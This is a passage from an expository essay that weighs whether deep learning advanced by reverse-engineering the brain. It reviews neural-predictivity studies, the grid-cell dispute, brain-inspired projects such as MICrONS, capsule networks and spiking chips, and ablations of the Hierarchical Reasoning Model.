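In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, including Idan Blank, who had also worked on the 2021 study, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. They noticed that earlier studies had randomly split the sentences between fitting the regression and testing it, so sentences from one passage could end up in both sets. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so the response to one sentence reveals a good deal about the response to its neighbour. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only this closeness in time and no information about language. It outperformed the language models and accounted for most of what they had explained.

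They then kept neighbouring sentences together and concentrated on the fMRI recordings of people reading. Two simple features, sentence length and position in the passage, now accounted for all of the untrained model's score. This removes most of the evidence that the transformer's architecture is brain-like. For the trained model, these two features and fixed vectors for individual words explained most of the score, once each pronoun had the vector of the noun it stood for. Word senses and sentence structure added a little more. So the trained model did match something linguistic in the brain, but a good part of the match came from information about single words that much simpler methods also provide.

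*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* raises a separate objection to the idea of a shared objective. It argues that language models fit brain recordings because they pick up a wide variety of linguistic features, which are useful for many purposes besides guessing the next word. Within a single model, the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best predict brain recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues had similarly found that GPT2-xl's middle layers matched the recordings better than its output layer did.

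The regression itself may favour networks whose activity varies in more independent ways, because they give it more patterns to combine, whether or not the brain uses the same ones. Three laboratories working on different brain regions and with different kinds of recording have found that such networks tend to score higher. But variety alone is not enough. When Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random vector as long as GPT2-xl's, the score averaged below 15%.

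### Better classifiers that match the brain less

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that today's best image networks are worse models of visual cortex than less accurate networks are. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the match rose with performance. They tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs many times while looking at different points, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made the neurons respond.

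The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less well it tended to predict these maps. This held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, including those trained on extra data, without labels, or to resist deliberately misleading images. The neurons responded mainly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, but the units that best matched them in the most accurate networks often responded to the background.

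Linsley and colleagues then retrained six networks, this time also rewarding them for relying on the parts of an image that people found useful for recognising the object. Volunteers playing an online game had marked these parts in 200,000 images. The retrained networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others in all three sets of recordings. Their architectures had not become more brain-like, so the problem lay mostly in what the original networks had learned from their training images. The experiment used few photographs and recordings from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, so the result may not hold for the whole area.

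Two years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) looked at a wider range of evidence in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for such comparisons, networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best of them explained about half of the variance, and scores fell beyond that point. In a collection of several hundred networks, 111 were about as accurate as people on a corrected version of ImageNet and four were more accurate. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones in 2019.

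Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were both associated with a better match to the brain, as the earlier studies had found. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found that no feature, including depth, number of weights and type of architecture, explained the differences in match. They think the most accurate networks have learned strategies unlike those of primates, such as using watermarks and backgrounds to identify an object.

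Other researchers have found a plateau instead of a decline. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 image networks under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training data grew, the match with neurons in the visual pathway levelled off, while the match with people's behaviour kept improving. A plateau and a decline both contradict the idea that the match with neurons keeps rising with performance, but only a decline would suggest that engineers are moving away from the brain's solution.

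### Size, training and data

Most of these studies compare already trained networks that differ in many ways at once. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta and in Paris instead trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, varying only the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image. They compared these versions with fMRI recordings of people's brains and with magnetic recordings, which track brain activity from moment to moment.

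Model size, amount of training and type of image all affected how closely the networks matched the brain. The largest models, with the most training on ordinary photographs, came closest. Models with the same architecture did less well when they were trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. Early in training, the networks resembled the areas that first process an image. They came to resemble the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only much later.

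These findings support Cannell's view on size and seem to conflict with those of Linsley and colleagues. But Raugel and colleagues' recordings came from people instead of monkeys, and covered the whole brain without resolving single neurons. Raugel and colleagues also varied size within one family of networks, whereas Linsley and colleagues ranked very different networks by their accuracy on ImageNet.

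The evidence on language models is similarly mixed. In 2023 Richard Antonello and colleagues tested models from 125 million to 30 billion weights and found that larger ones were steadily better at predicting fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The largest model was 240 times the size of the smallest and predicted the recordings about 15% better. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, followed eight sizes of language model through training. The match with the brain's language areas grew mainly while the models were learning the rules of language, and much less as they acquired world knowledge and reasoning. Once the models predicted words better than people do, further improvement was no longer associated with a better match. When the researchers gave the regression the same number of features from each model, larger models did not reliably match the brain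 better than smaller ones.

AlKhamissi and colleagues have a fairly natural explanation, which is that the language areas handle language while people reason largely with other parts of the brain, so a model that learns to reason goes beyond what the language areas do. Its correlation with those areas could then fall even if it still matched the brain as a whole. But if this explanation is right, scores from the language areas are no evidence that language models reason as people do.

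### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells, which fire in a regularly spaced pattern, seemed to be an especially striking case of convergence between networks and brains. In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction. Some units developed grid-like patterns without being explicitly trained to do so. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they need to solve the same problem.

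*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, explains when trained networks should develop hexagonal grids. In these experiments, a network usually outputs its position through simulated place cells, each most active at one location. According to the theory, a hexagonal grid emerges if the network's units cannot have negative firing rates and each place cell is suppressed in a ring around its preferred location. The trained networks also fitted recordings from animals better than hand-designed models did.

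Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, tested how much the result depends on such choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about a tenth of those had any grid-like units. The grids appeared under settings that Schaeffer and colleagues consider biologically wrong, and they lacked important properties of real grid cells. They did not appear when the target output was modeled on place cells with a simple peak and no ring of suppression. On this view, earlier researchers had unintentionally built the grids in through the form of the target output.

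Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, disputing that grid cells are so fragile. They argued that their published theory had already specified the conditions under which grid cells appear, so failures outside those conditions were expected. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that these conditions have nothing to do with path integration, which almost all the networks learn without developing grid cells.

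Both sides agree that the task alone is not enough, and they disagree mainly about whether the extra conditions reasonably describe a brain. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) favours theories that combine path integration with an efficient use of neurons and a code in which position is not simply a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. If that is right, the task matters only together with constraints that a network's designers have to supply.

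The networks without grids solved the same problem in another way, so a brain-like solution was possible but not inevitable. Anyone who had seen only the 2018 networks that developed grids would have overestimated how strongly the problem leads to that solution.

### A global workspace in language models

Some researchers compare networks with a theory of the brain instead of with recordings. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and their contents become conscious when they enter a small shared workspace that broadcasts them to the other processes. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described a structure in language models that resembles such a workspace.

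A transformer's design partly matches global workspace theory, because its residual connections let all later layers read each layer's results. It therefore does not have to learn a form of broadcasting from scratch. The theory's workspace also has limited capacity and keeps its contents active through loops between brain regions. A transformer has no such loops, except that it reads its own earlier text.

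The theory is uncertain. In 2025 a large collaboration that included its supporters published tests on 256 people. Some results fitted the theory, but the burst of brain activity it predicts when an image disappears was mostly missing. Finding that language models resemble what the theory describes would therefore be weak evidence that they resemble the brain, and still weaker evidence that they are conscious.

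### What a match says about how AI advanced

None of these comparisons shows that anyone copied the brain, and researchers mostly found the similarities after the networks already worked. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network won the ImageNet contest two years before Yamins and colleagues published theirs, and GPT-2 was two years old when Schrimpf and colleagues' results appeared. Gros observes that machine learning papers rarely discuss what their ideas might mean for biological brains, though attention is a partial exception.

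Similarities between trained networks and brains need not come from a shared design. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so they can easily pick up the same regularities as a human brain. Raugel and colleagues' work with satellite images shows how much the choice of data matters when the design stays the same. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that networks with different designs, including image networks and language models, also come to represent things more similarly as they improve. A brain could resemble these networks simply because it learns about the same world.

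Cannell can accept all this because his loose definition of reverse engineering requires only that engineers end up with the brain's essential solution. Aran Nayebi, who did his doctorate with Yamins, gives a similar definition in an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*. He takes reverse engineering to mean finding the abstract algorithms that make behaviour intelligent. This usually involves matching the activity of whole populations of neurons, but it doesn't require reproducing every biological detail.

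This reply is fair, but it changes what the brain account explains. If engineers reached brain-like solutions by training large networks on a lot of data, then chips, data and training methods explain the progress, and the likeness to brains describes the result. The likeness would explain the progress only if networks had improved because they became more like brains. The evidence offers little support for this. Linsley and colleagues' retrained networks became more like IT without losing accuracy, and the most accurate ordinary networks were less like it. Accuracy and likeness can evidently vary separately, at least at this level of performance.

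Nayebi points out that two brains of the same species respond differently to the same images, even in the same area, so a fair test should not penalize a model for differences that also exist between animals. Researchers can check whether a network predicts one monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do. If it does, the recordings give no reason to call the network less brain-like than a second monkey's brain.

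By that standard, the convergence claim would fail if networks of any design, trained on experience like a person's, kept improving at tasks that brains evolved to do while their match with brains kept falling. The decline in match beyond 70% accuracy on ImageNet is a finding of this kind for one visual area. Cannell could object that visual cortex is not for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and that his prediction concerns networks that learn to predict their input. Networks trained without labels are closer to the kind he describes. The ten in Linsley and colleagues' 2023 study showed the same decline as the rest, but the match with brains kept rising for Raugel and colleagues' networks. Testing the DINOv3 models on the monkey recordings would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or from how the two groups measured the brain.

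## Attempts to build AI by copying the brain

Projects that deliberately used knowledge of the brain are a more direct test of whether it helps engineers than similarities between brains and AI systems found afterwards. If this knowledge drives progress in AI, these projects should have done better than those that ignored it.

The test is slightly unfair, because people tend to stop calling ideas from the brain "brain-inspired" once they succeed. Fukushima modelled the neocognitron on the visual cortex, but few people would now describe a convolutional network as an attempt to copy the brain, so a list of "brain-inspired" projects leaves out the biggest success. However, most of the projects described here began after 2005, when neuroscientists knew far more than they did in Fukushima's day.

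### Two large research programmes

The MICrONS programme at IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sought to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain", according to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*. Its budget was $100 million, as reported in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Three teams were to study a cubic millimetre of cortex, find out how it computes, and turn the findings into better algorithms.

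The programme succeeded as neuroscience. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched film clips and artificial patterns. They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices over 12 days and spent six months imaging them with electron microscopes. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. In 1979 Francis Crick had used the wiring and firing of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for. One early finding is that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across visual areas.

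The benefit to AI is harder to find. IARPA's *MICrONS* claims that a "neurally informed" algorithm outperformed the state of the art in mid-2019 and that the final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult images, but it doesn't identify the algorithms or give any scores. Zhe Li and colleagues, some of them from the programme's team at Baylor College of Medicine, published work of this kind in 2019. They penalised an image network during training when its measure of the similarity between two images differed from that of the mouse's visual cortex. The network classified clean images about as well as an ordinary one and noisy images considerably better. This is a modest case of brain data improving a network, but the data were recordings of activity, not the wiring diagram.

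So far, AI has helped researchers make and interpret the brain map more than the map has helped them improve AI. Bae and colleagues used convolutional networks to trace the cells through the slices. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a deep network trained on the same mouse's responses to videos. The network helps researchers relate what each neuron does to its shape and position.

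The European Union's larger Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €607 million, two thirds of it from the EU. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who proposed it, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project never produced the simulation, but its results include a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors have begun to test for planning epilepsy surgery.

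The project's main contributions to AI were two large neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons, and learning methods to run on them. Guillaume Bellec and colleagues in Graz published one of these methods in 2020. In it, each synapse keeps a trace of its recent activity and combines it with an error signal. On speech and some Atari games, the method came close to backpropagation's results but did not surpass them. None of the main steps in AI between 2013 and 2023, from AlphaGo to GPT-4, depended on the project's findings.

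### Numenta and Vicarious

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on a theory of the neocortex. In its first major design, hierarchical temporal memory, each model neuron has many dendrites that recognise patterns and prepare the cell to fire before its input arrives. Only about 2% of the cells are active at a time, and they learn by a local rule similar to Hebb's. In 2016 Numenta's researchers used the design to predict taxi demand in New York and found it about as accurate as an LSTM and quicker to adapt when the pattern changed. The design was useful for detecting anomalies in streams of data, but was never competitive with deep learning on images or language.

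Numenta then tried adding sparsity to ordinary networks. In 2021 it reported that a sparse speech network ran about 100 times faster than a dense one on a reconfigurable chip, which engineers can wire to skip the missing connections. A GPU gains much less from irregular sparsity.

The Thousand Brains Project, now a separate non-profit, continues to build on Hawkins's theory. Its program, Monty, has modules based on columns of cells in the cortex. Each module builds a three-dimensional model of an object as a sensor moves over it, and the modules vote on what the object is. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues reported that Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects with far less computation than a vision transformer. The objects were simulated, and the task suited a program with a built-in representation of three-dimensional space, so it is not yet clear whether the advantage extends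 to cluttered photographs.

Dileep George, one of Numenta's founders, left to start another company, Vicarious. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, George (2017) argues that evolution found assumptions specific enough for fast learning but general enough for many tasks, and that neuroscience can help identify them. For example, the visual cortex has sideways connections that help join up contours, and it represents contours separately from surfaces. This separation may be why people can imagine a banana made of blankets.

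Vicarious built both features into a vision program. In 2017 George and his colleagues reported in *Science* that it read text in photographs better than deep networks, with 300 times less training data. It also broke the distorted-text puzzles that websites used to keep out bots. This is one of the best results for a design based on the cortex, and it supports George's claim about fast learning. But the program relied on clear outlines, such as those of letters, and others did not extend it to the range of images that convolutional networks handle. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022.

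### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton thought that pooling in convolutional networks discards too much information about where things are. He also thought networks had too little internal structure, and compared the groups of units he wanted to add to small columns of cells in the cortex. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published a working version. Each group, or capsule, outputs a vector whose length indicates the probability that a particular object or part is present, and whose direction encodes properties such as its angle and size.

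A capsule for a nose multiplies its vector u by a learned matrix W to predict the vector for the whole face. The capsule for a mouth does the same with its own matrix. If the two predictions agree, the parts probably belong to one face. The face capsule adds up the predictions,

s = Σ c·Wu

and the network increases the weight c of each prediction that points in the same direction as the result. It repeats this a few times for every image, a procedure known as routing by agreement.

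The capsule network misclassified 0.25% of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 79% of digits that had been stretched or rotated in ways it had not seen in training, compared with 66% for a convolutional network. On small colour photographs, however, its error rate was 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best ordinary networks. Sabour and colleagues suggested that this was because capsules tend to account for everything in a picture, including the background.

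Later tests cast doubt on the routing. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that several routing methods often did worse than giving all the connections equal or random weights. In 2023 Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues found that many capsules in deeper networks stopped responding to any input, so the networks did not build objects from parts as intended. Researchers still publish variants, mostly for small or specialised sets of images, but capsules have not displaced convolutional networks or transformers in any major use.

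### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

A spiking network copies the brain's all-or-nothing pulses, which most artificial networks leave out. Each unit adds its inputs to a running total, which usually leaks away slowly, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, nothing leaks and each step adds 0.4, the total reaches 1.2 at the third step, and the unit fires and resets.

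The main attraction of spiking networks is that they could save energy. A spike is either 0 or 1, so the receiving unit adds a weight instead of multiplying by it, and a silent unit requires no computation. Zador and colleagues note that a neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and that typical neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Units in artificial spiking networks often fire much more frequently. In 2024 Zhanglu Yan and colleagues in Singapore calculated that a spiking network that runs for five to ten steps per input uses less energy than a well-optimised ordinary network only if fewer than about 6% of its units fire at each step.

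The firing threshold in a spiking network has no usable slope, so researchers usually keep it when running the network forwards but replace it with a smooth curve during backpropagation. They therefore train most of the best spiking networks on GPUs, using a method that did not come from the brain.

Spiking networks have nearly caught up with ordinary networks on image recognition. In 2025, Man Yao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a spiking transformer with 173 million weights. This is close to ordinary transformers of similar size, although the best ordinary networks had reached about 91% by 2022. The spiking transformer's units output small whole numbers during training, and the researchers convert these into series of spikes afterwards.

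Another group at the Academy presented a spiking language model, SpikingBrain, in September 2025. They converted its 7-billion-weight version from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rather than training it from scratch, and it kept about 90% of the original's performance. It began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster, mainly because it used forms of attention that need less computation and do not require spikes. The model ran on GPUs, so its energy savings from spikes were estimates for future hardware.

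Tests on real neuromorphic chips have been smaller. In March 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The model avoided ordinary matrix multiplication by restricting its weights to −1, 0 and 1. Preliminary results suggested that it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. This shows that a neuromorphic chip can efficiently run a network designed for it, but the model is hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

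IBM's experience suggests which features of the brain are useful in a chip. In 2014 Dharmendra Modha's group presented TrueNorth, which had a million spiking neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. In 2023 the group presented its successor, NorthPole, which still keeps memory next to the arithmetic units to reduce data movement. The group dropped the spikes, which had made conventional networks hard to run. NorthPole runs these networks with low-precision numbers, and on a standard image network it did about 25 times as much work per unit of energy as a GPU made with similar technology.

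### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The systems in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, is more informative because other researchers analyzed its parts soon after its release. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by the brain.

In the cortex, areas at later stages of processing tend to integrate information over longer periods. HRM accordingly has a slow "high-level" module for planning and a fast "low-level" module for details. Both are small transformers, with 27 million weights in total. The low-level module updates its state twice, then the high-level module updates once, and this cycle runs twice. The network then produces an answer and determines whether to stop or repeat the process, up to 16 times.

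Wang and colleagues tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. Trained on about 1,000 examples, HRM solved 40.3% of the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model, solved 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved 21%.

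Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, where activity varies in more independent ways in higher areas than in lower ones. On a standard measure of this variety, HRM's high-level module scored 90 and its low-level module 30. That ratio is about 3, compared with 2.25 in the mouse. Before training, the two modules had nearly equal scores. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a basic principle of organisation, but acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational.

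ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, checked the claims. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

- **The two modules.** They replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, which also used more compute.
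- **The outer loop.** Letting the network revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with 16 passes did over 15 points better even when it had only one pass at test time.
- **The training puzzles.** With training restricted to the example pairs from the puzzles used in the test, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM had mostly learned those particular puzzles, not a general skill.
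- **Altered copies.** Rotating, flipping and recolouring the training puzzles helped a great deal, though 300 versions of each worked nearly as well as the original 1,000.

The hierarchy of fast and slow modules, the feature with the most specific basis in neuroscience, thus contributed little. But Wang and colleagues say the brain also inspired the outer loop. They list recurrent connections among their three principles, and say they got the idea of correcting the network after every pass from brain rhythms, which regulate when learning occurs. So the ablation is evidence against only one of the features they link to the brain. Engineers already had the loop, however. ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2018.

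Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the model further. She objected that the biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network instead of two four-layer ones. It still keeps two states, but she describes one as the current answer and the other as notes on how the network got there. With 7 million weights, it solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. (Larger language models were already ahead: her table gives Grok 4 66.7% and 16.0%.) She also tested variants on hard Sudokus:

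| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for backpropagation | 56.5% |

The last row is the most informative. HRM calculates slopes only for the final update of each module, which Wang and colleagues defended partly on the grounds that a brain could plausibly do something similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead backpropagated through a full round of updates. This took more memory and was much less biologically plausible, but it accounted for a 31-point difference.

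*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes about 11 points of TRM's score to voting across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. TRM solved no puzzles without the label that identifies each one.

Later work has reached similar conclusions about the hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with other networks on Sudokus. Networks that refined their answers repeatedly beat those that made a single pass, but a recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Small differences in accuracy mean little here, because the study used the released HRM and matched the other networks to it only broadly. The roles of HRM's two modules also changed between tasks. In Sudokus the high-level state held the developing solution, while in mazes the low-level state carried most of the information about the path until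 the final step.

### Money, chips and missing knowledge

Defenders of brain-based designs can argue that these designs never had a fair chance. Companies have spent far more on improving transformers than anyone has spent on capsules or cortical columns. Much of the money for MICrONS and the Human Brain Project went into measuring brains and building shared tools, not into training networks.

Chips and software have also been poorly suited to brain-inspired designs. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google examined capsule networks in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). In Hinton's second version, each connection multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications where an ordinary connection takes one. A GPU can do this arithmetic, but the standard libraries had fast code only for common operations such as large matrix products. To use that code, programmers had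 to rearrange the data, and the resulting programs wrote about a hundred times more to memory than necessary. Barham and Isard argued that this made it hard for researchers to find out whether capsule networks could outperform conventional ones, but did not claim that they would.

This defence supports much of the engineering account. If a brain-based idea succeeds only when it suits the available chips, knowing how the brain works is not enough, and hardware helps determine which parts of that knowledge engineers can use. The defence is also an instance of Hooker's hardware lottery, and just as hard to test. But it does not work for HRM, whose modules are ordinary transformers that run well on GPUs. A single researcher also beat HRM with a smaller, simpler network.

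Another defence is that neuroscientists still know too little. Ren and Xia (2024) write in *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* that neuroscience is hard to turn into algorithms because learning and memory are not fully understood. This is a good reason not to dismiss future attempts, but it weakens the claim that deep learning advanced by reverse-engineering the brain. If researchers in the 2020s do not understand the brain well enough to rebuild it, those who made deep learning work in 2012 can hardly have understood it well enough either.

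### Current proposals

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose adding three things to today's models: actions, structure at several levels of abstraction, and episodic memory (memory for particular events). They start from the observation that nearly all areas of the mouse cortex, including sensory ones, reflect movements the animal is about to make. A language model, by contrast, can describe an avocado as soft without ever having pressed one. They suggest using one network to predict what will happen and another to choose actions. The action network would send the predictor a copy of each planned action, as the brain's motor areas do.

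Language models already use tools and learn from the results, but Rao and colleagues call these tool uses "pseudo-actions" because one network produces both the predictions and the actions. They expect separate networks to reduce false statements and make models easier to interpret. So far, related designs have worked on small problems in vision and navigation. A convincing test would train one model of each kind on the same experience with the same compute, then compare their errors in new situations.

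Other proposals concern rewards. In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued that the brain trains different areas with different objectives, which change as an animal develops. Byrnes has a related theory in which the brainstem and hypothalamus supply mostly inborn rewards, and other parts of the brain learn to predict them from abstract thoughts. For instance, someone can feel uneasy at the word "spider" without seeing one. A brain-based reward system would have to do better than the networks that language model developers already train to predict people's preferences, for example by producing sound behaviour in situations where nobody had supplied ratings. Neuroscientists would first have to describe the inborn rewards precisely enough to program them.

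Zador and colleagues suggest judging progress by an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like a real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The test would measure whether AI had animals' abilities, but a company could pass it with a large transformer trained on many simulated dams. Crediting neuroscience would also require evidence that the winning design used a finding about the brain and performed worse without it.

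Episodic memory comes closest to such a test. In 2024 Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues gave language models a memory that divides a long text into events. A new event starts where the next word is surprising, which is how people seem to divide up experience. When the model retrieves an event, it also retrieves the neighbouring ones, because people who remember one thing tend to recall what happened just before and after. In their first report, the method scored about 4% higher than an earlier one that cuts the text into fixed-length blocks. Since the new method changed both the boundaries and the retrieval, the score does not show how much each contributed. If surprise-based boundaries still helped at larger scales, with retrieval and compute held equal, that would be good evidence that a finding about human memory had improved a language model.
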